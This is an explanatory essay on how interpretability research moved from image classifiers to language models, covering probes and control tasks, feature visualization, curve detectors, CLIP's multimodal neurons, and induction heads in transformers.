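# How access to language models changed interpretability research

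## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what happens inside a trained neural network. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers that its behaviour depends on, and nobody writes down what those numbers mean. Interpretability researchers examine the trained network to try to work out what it represents at each stage and how it gets from input to output.

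Around 2020 the best-known interpretability research dealt with image classifiers. By 2026 most of it dealt with language models, including ones that companies sell to the public. Did language models bring interpretability new findings, or mostly new places to apply old methods? In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (late 2025), Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind held that more capable models bring "new questions within empirical reach", but also thought that most existing techniques work poorly on the behaviours that now matter. Saphra and Wiegreffe's history of the field, *Mechanistic?* (2024), argued that researchers who moved from images to language often reinvented tools that computational linguists already had. Both views can be right, since one concerns questions and the other concerns methods. Distinguishing new questions from new methods requires some vocabulary.

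### Neurons, activations and directions

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using multipliers fixed by training (the weights), and passes a new list to the next layer. Each position in such a list is a neuron, and the number there is its activation, which varies with the input.

Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a neuron in an image classifier called InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They generated images that excite the neuron to check whether these had some subtle element in common, but the images showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny bumpers instead of a shared element. Polysemantic neurons make a network very hard to trace because, if a neuron with five meanings feeds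 another with five meanings, the single connection between them stands for 25 relations that nobody can examine separately.

Researchers usually respond by looking for features instead. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. Olah and colleagues proposed that features correspond to directions, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. Consider an invented example with two neurons and four sentences. Suppose the direction for "this text is in French" has the weights 0.6 and 0.8.

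| Sentence | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | 0.6 × neuron 1 + 0.8 × neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, A | 5 | 0 | 3.0 |
| French, B | 1 | 3 | 3.0 |
| English, C | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| English, D | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |

Neither neuron alone is a reliable sign of French, because neuron 1 has the value 1 for both sentence B and sentence C, and neuron 2 has the value 0 for both A and C. The weighted sum separates the languages cleanly. The same direction can also be used to change activations. Adding twice the direction, (1.2, 1.6), to the activations of sentence C gives (2.2, 1.6), whose weighted sum is 2.6, close to the French sentences. A direction used this way is called a steering vector. An experiment is needed to find out whether the network then produces French.

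Suppose a second direction, with weights 0.8 and −0.6, tracks whether the text is a recipe. The two directions are at right angles (0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0), so changing one reading doesn't change the other. But neuron 1 rises for both French and recipes, so it looks polysemantic when viewed alone. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) lists this mismatch between feature directions and neurons as the simplest explanation of polysemantic neurons. A stronger hypothesis is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons, so their directions must overlap and interfere slightly.

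The idea that features are directions is a working assumption. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) found support for it in the many cases where researchers can read or change what a model represents using simple weighted sums. They also listed counterexamples, including features spread over several interacting sets of directions, and concluded that the assumption is a useful approximation but not a universal law. Even when researchers can use a direction to read or change a feature, it may be only one of several places where the model represents that feature.

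A circuit is a set of connected features or components that carry out an identifiable computation. Olah and colleagues could follow how InceptionV1 combines eyes, snout, fur and tongue into a dog's head. A claim about a circuit is stronger than a claim about a feature because it concerns how the network computes a result. Testing a circuit claim usually means interfering with the network. A common technique is activation patching, in which a researcher replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another and sees how the output changes.

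### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design introduced in 2017. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that might come next. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how transformers work internally, and most later work in the field relies on that description.

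The model first turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. A series of layers follows, each with an attention part and an MLP part (short for multi-layer perceptron, the older and plainer kind of network). Neither part overwrites the list. Each reads it, computes something, and adds the result back in. The running sum is the residual stream. If h₀ is the embedding, and aₖ and mₖ are what the attention and MLP parts of layer k add, then after layer n the stream at a given token is

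hₙ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ).

The attention part consists of several attention heads, which work in parallel to move information between tokens. Each head compares the current token with those before it, gives each earlier token a weight, and copies a weighted mixture of information from their streams into the current token's stream. The MLP part works on each token separately. It typically maps the stream to neurons numbering four times the stream's size, applies a simple non-linear function to each neuron, and maps the result back to the original size.

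Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can ask how much any one head or MLP layer contributed to it. The architecture doesn't single out the stream's individual entries, so one could rotate the whole space, rotate the weights to match, and get exactly the same behaviour. There is no reason, then, to expect the 17th number in the stream to mean anything by itself, which is why researchers tend to describe the stream in terms of directions. Single neurons inside an MLP layer are more likely to be meaningful, because the non-linear function there acts on each neuron separately.

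The stream also has far fewer entries than there are neurons using it. It has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, but halfway through a 50-layer transformer, 25 MLP layers have already written to it, each with four times as many neurons as the stream has entries. That makes 100 neurons for every entry, as Elhage and colleagues pointed out, and about as many neurons in the remaining layers will read from it.

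### Probes and their pitfalls

The oldest widely used way to find out what activations contain is the probe, a simple classifier trained on them. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviewed the method after several years of heavy use. A researcher runs sentences through a trained network, records the activations at some layer, and labels each with a property such as the word's part of speech. The researcher then trains a second, much smaller model to predict the label from the activation, leaving the original network unchanged. A linear probe learns one weight per neuron for each label, so in the French example it would learn weights of roughly 0.6 and 0.8.

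Belinkov asked what a probe's accuracy of 87.8% should be compared with. Probes can extract a good deal of information even from networks with random weights, so accuracy well above guessing does not show that training put the property in the network.

A probe may also learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model's representations. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word occurs, and trained the probe to predict those tags. Since the tags have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can do well only by memorising which word has which tag. The gap between its accuracy on the real task and on this control task is its selectivity. They tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model built on recurrent networks, which process text one word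 after another. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Accuracy on the real task alone would barely have distinguished the two probes. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 neurons left that accuracy almost unchanged and raised selectivity to 16.6.

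The control can also reverse a conclusion about the network. Probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), which suggests that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that the first layer may simply make words easier to identify.

Tiago Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 against keeping probes simple, because the most powerful probe gives the best estimate of how much information the activations hold. They are correct if the question is whether the information is there at all. But that is a weak question, because a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve the whole input. To explain a network, researchers need to know what information later layers can easily access, and a simple probe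 is better for measuring that.

A harder problem is that a probe cannot show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. Belinkov described two experiments with contrasting results. In 2018 Mario Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for singular and plural subjects to adjust a language model's activations, and the model got better at making verbs agree, which suggests that it was using the information. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed properties that probes could read very accurately, and this did not necessarily make the model's predictions much worse. Finding a property with a probe is therefore a reason to intervene on it, because only an intervention shows whether the property affects the output.

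Finally, someone has to choose the property and label the examples beforehand. Researchers can use a probe to confirm a suspicion, but it is poorly suited to finding something they hadn't thought to look for.

### Three kinds of novelty

In the sociology of science, *What Types of Novelty Are Most Disruptive?* (Leahey, Lee and Funk, 2023) distinguished new results, new theories and new methods in highly cited papers. New methods tended to make later researchers overlook the older work those methods built on, new theories tended to do this less, and new results had no robust effect either way. A slightly different division is useful in interpretability, because the networks being studied keep changing. A study can introduce a new method, a new thing to study or a new finding, and many studies introduce only one of these.

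A method counts as new if it did not exist before in any field, under any name. Running an existing method on a bigger network does not make it new, but modifying it does if the change lets researchers do something they could not do with the earlier version.

A research topic counts as new if no one could have asked the question about an earlier model. Questions about parts of speech apply to ELMo as well as its successors. But it makes no sense to ask whether an image classifier recognises that it is being tested, because nothing it does could count as an answer.

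The test for a finding is whether an earlier model would have shown the same result if somebody had looked. This is the hardest test to apply because often nobody looked. The best evidence comes from running the same analysis on an older or smaller model. Without that comparison, the answer rests on judgement, which is less reliable when only the company that owns a model can inspect it.

Probes are a good first case. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes for two open-weight language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, that take an activation from one point in a model's written-out reasoning and predict whether patching it into another run will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting the position. The researchers therefore adapted Hewitt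 and Liang's control, shuffling the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes at the layers they focused on still beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Probing dates from the 2010s and the control from 2019, but written-out reasoning is a new thing to study, since ELMo did not produce it. The finding required a model that does, but not one of the largest.

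In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) pointed to a similar combination in Anthropic's study of whether a Claude Sonnet model could tell that it was being tested. In that study, simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

### What existed before 2021

Three lines of earlier work matter most for judging what was new. Computational linguists had studied neural networks that process language the longest. Jeffrey Elman analysed the internal states of a small recurrent network in 1991. In 2015, Arne Köhn and, separately, Abhijeet Gupta and colleagues trained what were probably the first probes, on lists of numbers representing single words. Studies of recurrent networks multiplied from 2016, and the field's own workshop, BlackboxNLP, began in 2018. Researchers then turned to BERT, a transformer built by Jacob Devlin and colleagues at Google, and by 2020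 they had produced enough work on it for Anna Rogers and colleagues to survey it as "BERTology". According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Jesse Vig and colleagues and, separately, Atticus Geiger and colleagues first applied activation patching to neural networks that same year.

Sparse coding came from neuroscience. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field published the work that later researchers cite most. Michael Lewicki and Terrence Sejnowski followed in 2000, and Honglak Lee and colleagues in 2006. Barez and colleagues trace today's sparse autoencoders directly to this work.

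Interpretability work on image classifiers grew rapidly alongside deep learning. In 2014, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualised what the layers of an image classifier detect, and Karen Simonyan and colleagues published maps of the pixels that most affect a classification. Julius Adebayo and colleagues cast doubt on such maps in 2018. Chris Olah and colleagues began publishing work on visualising features in 2017, and in March 2020 *Zoom In* opened their series on the circuits of InceptionV1.

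## Curve detectors and multimodal neurons in vision models

When *Zoom In* appeared in March 2020, most researchers who wanted to explain an image classifier used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classification. A saliency map of a dog photograph might highlight the snout, but it does not show how the network gets from those pixels to the label "dog". Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for work that tries to explain that process. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that he wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which other researchers had begun to distrust. They consider the approach new within computer vision, although computational linguists had already linked individual neurons in language models to sentiment and syntax.

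Olah's team at OpenAI worked mainly on InceptionV1, a classifier that Google researchers built in 2014 to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, including about a hundred breeds of dog. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so each layer applies the same small grids of weights at every position in the image. Each pattern detector therefore has a copy at every position, and the team usually counted all the copies as one neuron.

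### Making an image that excites a neuron

The weights in a classifier's first layer are easy to interpret because their inputs are the red, green and blue values of pixels. In deeper layers, a weight connects two neurons whose meanings aren't known in advance. In the 2021 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah compared neurons to the variables in a computer program and weights to its instructions. The instructions make no sense without knowing what the variables hold, so his team had to start with the neurons.

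The simplest way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run many photographs through the network and collect those that excite it most. These dataset examples can mislead. If most show clocks, the neuron might be responding to the round rim, the numerals or the hands. Feature visualization, which Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced in 2009, avoids this problem by building an image from scratch to excite the neuron. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) explained how to make the method work well.

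The procedure starts with an image of random noise. For every pixel, the computer calculates how much a slight change in its value would raise or lower the neuron's activation. It then changes all the pixels a little in the directions that raise the activation, and repeats the calculation on the result:

new image = old image + step size × gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels.

Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust a network's weights, but here the weights stay fixed and only the image changes. Everything in the final image is there because it raised the activation, so Olah and his co-authors argued that the method separates causes from mere correlations.

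However, this procedure alone mostly produces fine-grained noise that excites the neuron strongly but shows nothing recognisable. Researchers therefore add constraints. They can penalise sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, or shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. They can also restrict the search to images from a second network trained to produce realistic pictures. This gives the most photographic results, but makes it hard to tell which parts of the picture came from the neuron and which from the second network.

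A single image can also show only part of what excites a neuron, so *Feature Visualization* describes making several images at once and rewarding differences between them. One neuron's basic image showed eyes and the top of a dog's head, which suggested a head detector. The varied images shared a fur texture, and some had no eyes. The dataset examples supported the interpretation that the neuron detected fur, and they included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

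### Ten neurons that respond to curves

Many researchers doubted that neurons deep in a classifier represented anything so definite. Some thought that networks relied mainly on texture and that earlier studies had misread the neurons they described. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) picked a test case that sceptics might accept. Nearly everyone agreed that first-layer neurons detect edges, and curves are only a modest step from edges. Curves are also easy to draw artificially, and the neurons that detect them are close enough to the input for researchers to trace every connection back to the pixels.

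The study concerned ten neurons in an early layer called 3b, each of which responds to curves in a particular orientation. Feature visualization produced curves every time, even when the researchers optimized for variety. They then studied neuron 379 in detail. It activated in 11% of cases across the dataset, mostly weakly. Nick Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron, sorting them into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing another way. The strongest activations came almost entirely from curves. Straight lines tended to fall near the activation threshold, and curves turned by more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation gave the most negative values.

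The results were less clear for weak activations, where many images were labelled "unrelated". The researchers weighted each activation by how often it occurs and estimated that curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's average output. They attributed much of the remainder to labelling errors. When they traced which earlier neurons had excited neuron 379, they found faint curves that Cammarata had missed in many images. This is a weaker argument than the labelling itself, because it uses the network's internals to correct labels that were meant to be an independent check.

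Photographs contain few clean curves, so the team also drew its own, varying their orientation and radius. Some drawings excited the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average on the dataset. Colour and brightness made little difference, but the neurons responded less as the curves became more angular. When the researchers rotated a photograph that excited one curve detector, its activation fell and that of the detector for the next orientation rose. The team borrowed both methods, artificial drawings and rotation, from neuroscientists who study vision in animals.

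The curve detectors are fragile, since barely visible changes to a drawn curve could move an activation by several standard deviations. The feature visualizations also showed small lines at right angles to the curve, and the team had several explanations for these but did not favour any of them. Still, the experiments had different weaknesses and all supported the claim that the neurons detect curves, which makes it unlikely that they mainly detect something else.

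### Reading the circuit from the weights

That evidence concerns what excites the neurons. To explain how the network detects curves, the researchers had to examine the connections between neurons. A neuron in this network outputs the weighted sum of earlier activations plus a fixed number, or zero if that total is negative.

A simplified, invented example shows how such a sum can detect a curve. Suppose a neuron that should respond to an arch receives input from line detectors at three positions. On the left, its weights are +1 for a rising line and −1 for a falling one. In the middle, its weight is +1 for a level line. On the right, its weights are +1 for a falling line and −1 for a rising one. The fixed number is −2.

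| Shape | Left | Middle | Right | Total after subtracting 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Level line | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Upside-down arch | −1 | +1 | −1 | −3 | 0 |

The real circuit works the same way but has many more parts. Olah and colleagues describe the curve detectors in 3b as getting most of their input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. The weights between a simple and a full curve detector form a five-by-five grid, with one weight for each relative position. When the two detectors have similar orientations, the positive weights trace out the curve, so each point along it adds to the full detector's input. When the orientations are opposed, the weights along the curve are negative. The next layer uses the curve detectors to build detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes.

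In the strictest test, described in *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand, following their account of the algorithm, and compared its curve neurons with those of InceptionV1. The two sets responded similarly to drawn curves over a range of radii and orientations, although the handmade neurons handled colour and texture less well. A wrong account would probably have failed this test, but the result shows only that the described algorithm is enough to detect curves. The trained network also has many smaller weights whose role the team did not understand.

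The curve circuit has about 50,000 parameters. In a 2021 call for research proposals for Open Philanthropy, Olah called it the largest circuit anyone had reverse-engineered. Its symmetry made the work manageable. The weights for one orientation are roughly a rotated copy of those for another, so a researcher who understands one detector mostly understands its neighbours. Olah estimated that such symmetries can cut the work on the early layers by a factor of up to 50. By his count, researchers had by then reverse-engineered about 30% of InceptionV1's neurons, more than in any other modern network.

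### Three claims about neural networks

*Zoom In* used examples like this one to support three general claims. Olah and colleagues called the claims speculative and compared them to three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims are still accepted, but the third was badly wrong.

The researchers claimed that networks consist of understandable features, which correspond to directions and often to single neurons. The curve detectors support this claim, but anyone might have guessed that a vision model would detect curves. A better example is a family of neurons called high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other. The researchers had not expected these neurons and at first found them confusing. They eventually concluded that the neurons help to find the edges of objects against blurred backgrounds. The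 same kinds of tests they had used on the curve detectors also worked on these neurons.

Olah and colleagues also claimed that researchers can understand circuits, which are formed by the connections between features. Apart from the curves, their main example was how InceptionV1 detects dog heads. The network has one pathway for heads facing left and another for heads facing right, and at each of several layers the two suppress each other. A later neuron then combines them and responds to heads facing either way. The network could have reached a similar result by responding to any jumble of fur, eyes and snout, and the researchers were surprised that training had produced something more orderly. They also argued that claims about small circuits are easy to falsify, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change.

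The third claim, universality, was that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Olah and colleagues had found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four classifiers of different designs, and had seen some of these features in networks trained on pictures of places instead of objects. They admitted that this evidence was anecdotal and covered only a few simple features. If the claim holds, researchers can catalogue features once and recognise them in later models. If it mostly fails, they have to start again with each important model, and the team thought researchers would then have to concentrate on a few models that matter to society and hope that those stopped changing every year.

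### A vision model trained with captions

In January 2021 OpenAI announced CLIP, which learns from images and their captions. One network turns an image into a list of numbers and another does the same for text. Training brings the lists for an image and its own caption closer together and pushes the lists for mismatched pairs apart. Researchers can study the image network with the tools they used on InceptionV1. Captions give this network far more to learn than 1,000 category names do, because distinguishing politicians, holidays and moods as well as objects helps it match a photograph with its caption.

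*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) described a neuron in the vision model that responds to photographs of a person in a Spider-Man costume, drawings of Spider-Man and pictures of the written word "spider". Another neuron responds to the colour yellow and to the written words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". The researchers called such neurons multimodal, after a 2005 study in which Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues found a neuron in a human brain that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name.

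Goh and colleagues also found neurons for emotions, regions of the world, religions and times of day. They studied one for Donald Trump by hand-labelling about 650 images. More than 90% of the images that activated it by over 30 standard deviations were related to Trump, and it responded more weakly to his close associates, such as Mike Pence. For comparison, they showed that a neuron for human faces in InceptionV1 responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings of them or to text.

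In the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah called the discoveries in CLIP "qualitatively different" from earlier ones. He said the difference was in the later layers. CLIP's early layers contain much the same features as other vision models, which he took as more evidence for universality.

The methods used to study CLIP's neurons were old. *Multimodal neurons*, OpenAI's announcement of the study, lists feature visualization and dataset examples as the two tools, and describes many of the classical techniques as "directly applicable to CLIP". Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh first noticed the Spider-Man neuron while looking at dataset examples, the simplest technique available. The team had already found the neurons when it developed variants of feature visualization during the project, including one that makes separate images for facets such as faces, logos and written text.

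Goh and colleagues acknowledged that earlier models might contain multimodal neurons that nobody had noticed, and their comparison with InceptionV1 concerned a single neuron. The stronger reason to think that the finding depended on a newer model is how the models were trained. Connecting the written word "lemon" with the colour yellow was of little use for InceptionV1's task, but it is useful for learning from captions. The researchers found multimodal neurons in CLIP models of every size they examined, and similar features in an experimental version trained to predict captions word by word. The captions therefore seem to matter more than the model's size or the exact training method. The researchers had made new findings by applying nearly unchanged methods to a richer model, before they turned to language models.

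Goh and colleagues pointed out that researchers expect models of text to have abstract features for topics. They suggested that the vision model acquired similar features because it had to match its output to text. Finding them in a network that processes only pictures was new.

The discovery also suggested that text in a picture could change its classification, since written words excite the same neurons as the things they name. When the team overlaid the word "iPod" eight times on a photograph of a meerkat, CLIP classified it as an iPod with 95.5% confidence. Handwritten labels on real objects often changed the classification too. These errors show that the response to text affects the output, which researchers could not establish just by looking at the pictures that excite a neuron. They do not show that CLIP failed to detect the animal, because it had to choose one label from a list.

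In his call for proposals, Olah also pointed out that the team had found neurons related to age, religion, disability, pregnancy and parental status. Most research on bias in machine learning dealt with race and gender. A probe would have revealed the neuron for parental status only if someone had thought to look for it.

### What critics objected to

One fair criticism of this work is that the examples were hand-picked. *Feature Visualization* shows random directions that, according to the caption, the researchers selected for being interpretable, and the team chose curve detectors partly because they were easy to study. Goh and colleagues partly addressed this by classifying a sample of 50 neurons from one late layer of CLIP. They judged 76% interpretable, 18% polysemantic and 6% uninterpretable, but with so small a sample, the true share of interpretable neurons could be anywhere between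 64% and 88%. The researchers also made these judgements themselves, and what counts as a single meaning is partly a matter of opinion. Cammarata and colleagues gave the example of a neuron that looks like an upward-facing curve detector with confusing extra responses, but actually responds to the rims of cups and pans viewed from an angle.

The work was also slow. The team expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months. They explained that anyone can grasp the basics of a neuron family in seconds from feature visualizations and dataset examples, and that the long investigation was meant to check whether such quick impressions are right. That is a reasonable defence of the curve study, but tracing circuits was still slow, and the largest language models of 2021 had hundreds of billions of parameters, more than two million times as many as the curve circuit.

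Olah accepted that scale was the approach's main weakness. He hoped that researchers would find more regularities like the rotated copies among curve detectors, and that larger models might in some ways be easier to understand, an expectation he had voiced in 2019. He also thought society might pay for a great deal of human labour if the stakes were high enough. *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, written by a supporter of the research, went further. It argued that the field's real problem was that researchers almost never understood even small pieces well, and that once they knew which steps led to understanding, they could probably automate those steps cheaply enough for the largest models. Neither reply included a demonstration, so the objection was still unresolved in 2021.

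Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, were a more basic difficulty because extra labour would not remove them. Olah described an imaginary audit in which a neuron for "female" excites one for "nurse" and suppresses one for "doctor", which is evidence of bias. An auditor could conclude little from finding that a neuron for wheels, women and trees excites one for cars, nurses and waterfalls.

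InceptionV1 contains an example of how such mixtures arise. One layer has a neuron that detects cars, with wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer spreads this feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The earlier layer had already separated cars from dogs, so the mixture can't be due to a failure to distinguish them. Olah and colleagues interpreted it as superposition, which does little harm here as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. They based this interpretation on a few circuits and had no way to undo the mixing, but they hoped that someone might "unfold" a network into pure features or train one without mixtures.

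CLIP could often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, sometimes down to the neighbourhood, but OpenAI's researchers found no San Francisco neuron and no simple combination of neurons for "California" and "city". They suspected that the model stores the information as a direction or in some more complicated form. *Feature Visualization* had already reported that random directions are often interpretable, though less often than single neurons, but its team had almost no idea how to find the meaningful ones. The ten curve detectors also leave gaps in the range of orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports additional curve features that fill some of these gaps, found with sparse autoencoders, which researchers had by then developed on language models.

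## Attention-head circuits in small language models

By 2021 several of the researchers behind the image-classifier work, including Olah, had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and switched from studying images to studying text. For their first report on transformers, Elhage and colleagues trained very small models with no MLP layers and at most two layers of attention. GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, had 96 layers, each with both attention and an MLP. The team started with attention partly because the work in *Zoom In* had not prepared them for it, and partly because they had made much less progress with MLP layers, which they called a major weakness of their work.

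Researchers can describe models this small almost completely. A transformer with no attention layers can predict the next token only from the current one, so it learns which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". With one attention layer, the model also learns rules of the form "if A appeared anywhere earlier and the current token is B, then C is more or less likely". With two layers, a head in the second can use the output of a head in the first. The team found that such pairs of heads continue patterns from earlier in the text, and named the second head of the pair an induction head.

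### Where a head attends and what it copies

The explanation depends on splitting an attention head into two parts. Write xᵢ for the residual stream at token i. The head gives a score to token i itself and to every token j before it:

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ M xⱼ.

An operation called softmax turns these scores into positive weights wᵢⱼ that add up to 1. Researchers say that a head "attends" to the tokens with large weights. The head then adds a weighted mixture to the stream at token i:

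outputᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ V xⱼ.

Training sets an attention head's two matrices. The query-key (QK) matrix, M, determines where the head attends, and the output-value (OV) matrix, V, determines what it copies from there. Programmers don't usually write attention this way because it would run slowly, but Elhage and colleagues showed that it is mathematically equivalent to the usual form. Writing it this way lets researchers study each matrix separately.

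### An induction head step by step

Suppose the text so far is A B C A, where the letters stand for any tokens. An induction head makes B the likely next token.

In the first step, a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends from each token to the one before it and copies that earlier token's identity into the current token's residual stream.

| Position | Token | Information from the previous-token head |
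|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none |
| 2 | B | follows A |
| 3 | C | follows B |
| 4 | A | follows C |

In the second step, the induction head's M compares the current token, A, at position 4 with the "follows" information at every position. Only position 2 matches. If its score is 6 and the other three scores are 0 (invented numbers), softmax gives position 2 over 99% of the weight.

The third step is copying. The induction head's V reads only the identity of the token at position 2, which is B, and writes it into the stream at position 4, where it raises B's score as the next token. B's identity did not affect where the head attended.

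A single layer can't do this, because the score for position 2 depends only on the streams at positions 2 and 4, and without an earlier head the stream at position 2 contains nothing about what came before B. The rule also works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training, so the model isn't using a memorised table.

Elhage and colleagues had identified induction heads by examining weights, which becomes much harder in models with MLP layers. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, therefore defined them by behaviour. They fed each model a random sequence of tokens twice over. A head counts as an induction head if, during the repeat, it attends to the token that followed the current one last time and makes that token more likely. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a formula for the attention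 half of this test. For a sequence of N tokens that occurs twice, it averages the weights

w(i, i − N + 1)

over the positions i in the second copy, leaving out the last. With the sequence A B C D E, the second A is at position 6, and 6 − 5 + 1 = 2, the position of the first B. A head that always attends to the right place scores 1.

The behavioural definition can group together heads that work differently inside. Olsson and colleagues saw signs that some induction heads in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, find the earlier A and then shift its position forward by one.

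### The link to in-context learning

Language models predict later parts of a text better than earlier parts. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model has more text to draw on while its weights stay the same. Many use the term more narrowly for few-shot learning, in which the model solves a task after seeing a few solved examples in its prompt. Few-shot learning attracted a lot of attention when GPT-3 proved good at it. Olsson and colleagues chose the broader meaning, which doesn't depend on a choice of tasks.

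"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures in-context learning as the difference in a model's average loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The paper reports this score for 34 models at many points in training. Most were small models with one to six layers, with or without MLP layers, and six were "full-scale" models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters.

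In every standard model with more than one layer, the difference grew abruptly, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same window, and a visible bump appeared in the otherwise smooth overall training curve. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

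The errors changed as one would expect from heads that copy. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models got much better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

This evidence is correlational. At that point in training, a model might be learning to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms at once. To test this, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could blend the information used to match a token with the same information from the previous token, which makes the previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. Making induction easier was therefore enough to make the improvement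 happen earlier, although other mechanisms may also contribute in larger models.

The most direct evidence came from more than 50,000 ablations, in which the team removed single heads from trained models and measured what got worse. In small models without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. Removing most other heads raised the in-context learning score, apparently because a model that is worse at ordinary prediction benefits more from copying. In small models with MLP layers, removing induction heads also reduced in-context learning, but the researchers considered this only suggestive evidence that those heads are the main cause. Attention and MLP layers can interact in these models, which makes one head's contribution harder to isolate.

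Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on the full-scale models, explaining that the computation needed for a full set grows faster than model size. They also had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each of these models, compared with 200 of each small one, so changes that appear at the same time are weaker evidence of a link. They rated their evidence that induction heads provide most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but medium and correlational for large models.

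One head in the 13-billion-parameter model passes the copying test on random tokens and also attends from a word in a German sentence to the matching place in its English and French versions. Another handles an invented puzzle made up of lines such as "July lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. On average, about 65% of that head's attention goes to earlier lines of the right type. These examples make it plausible that literal copying is a special case of a more general matching process. But the researchers picked the examples, and a few heads can't show how much of a large model's in-context learning works this way.

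Larger models can also form other combinations of heads that two-layer models don't have room for. Olsson and colleagues considered this the most convincing alternative explanation. If all such combinations form at the same moment in training, induction heads might account for only a minority of the improvement.

### What later ablations found

Later researchers ran the missing ablations in larger models, and the results depended on which meaning of in-context learning they tested. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate, such as giving the opposite of a word. When they removed the top heads of each kind, they spared any in the top 2% for the other kind, because some heads score fairly high on both measures. Across 19 language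 tasks with 100 prompts each, few-shot performance depended mainly on the function-vector heads.

Olsson and colleagues, though, had measured the fall in loss over a text, and their result has held up better on that measure. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports both tests on three models with different designs. In all three, removing function-vector heads damaged few-shot learning more than removing induction heads did, while the reverse was true for the loss measure. The damage from removing induction heads also grew with position in the text, as one would expect if those heads copy earlier material, since later positions have more of it to copy from.

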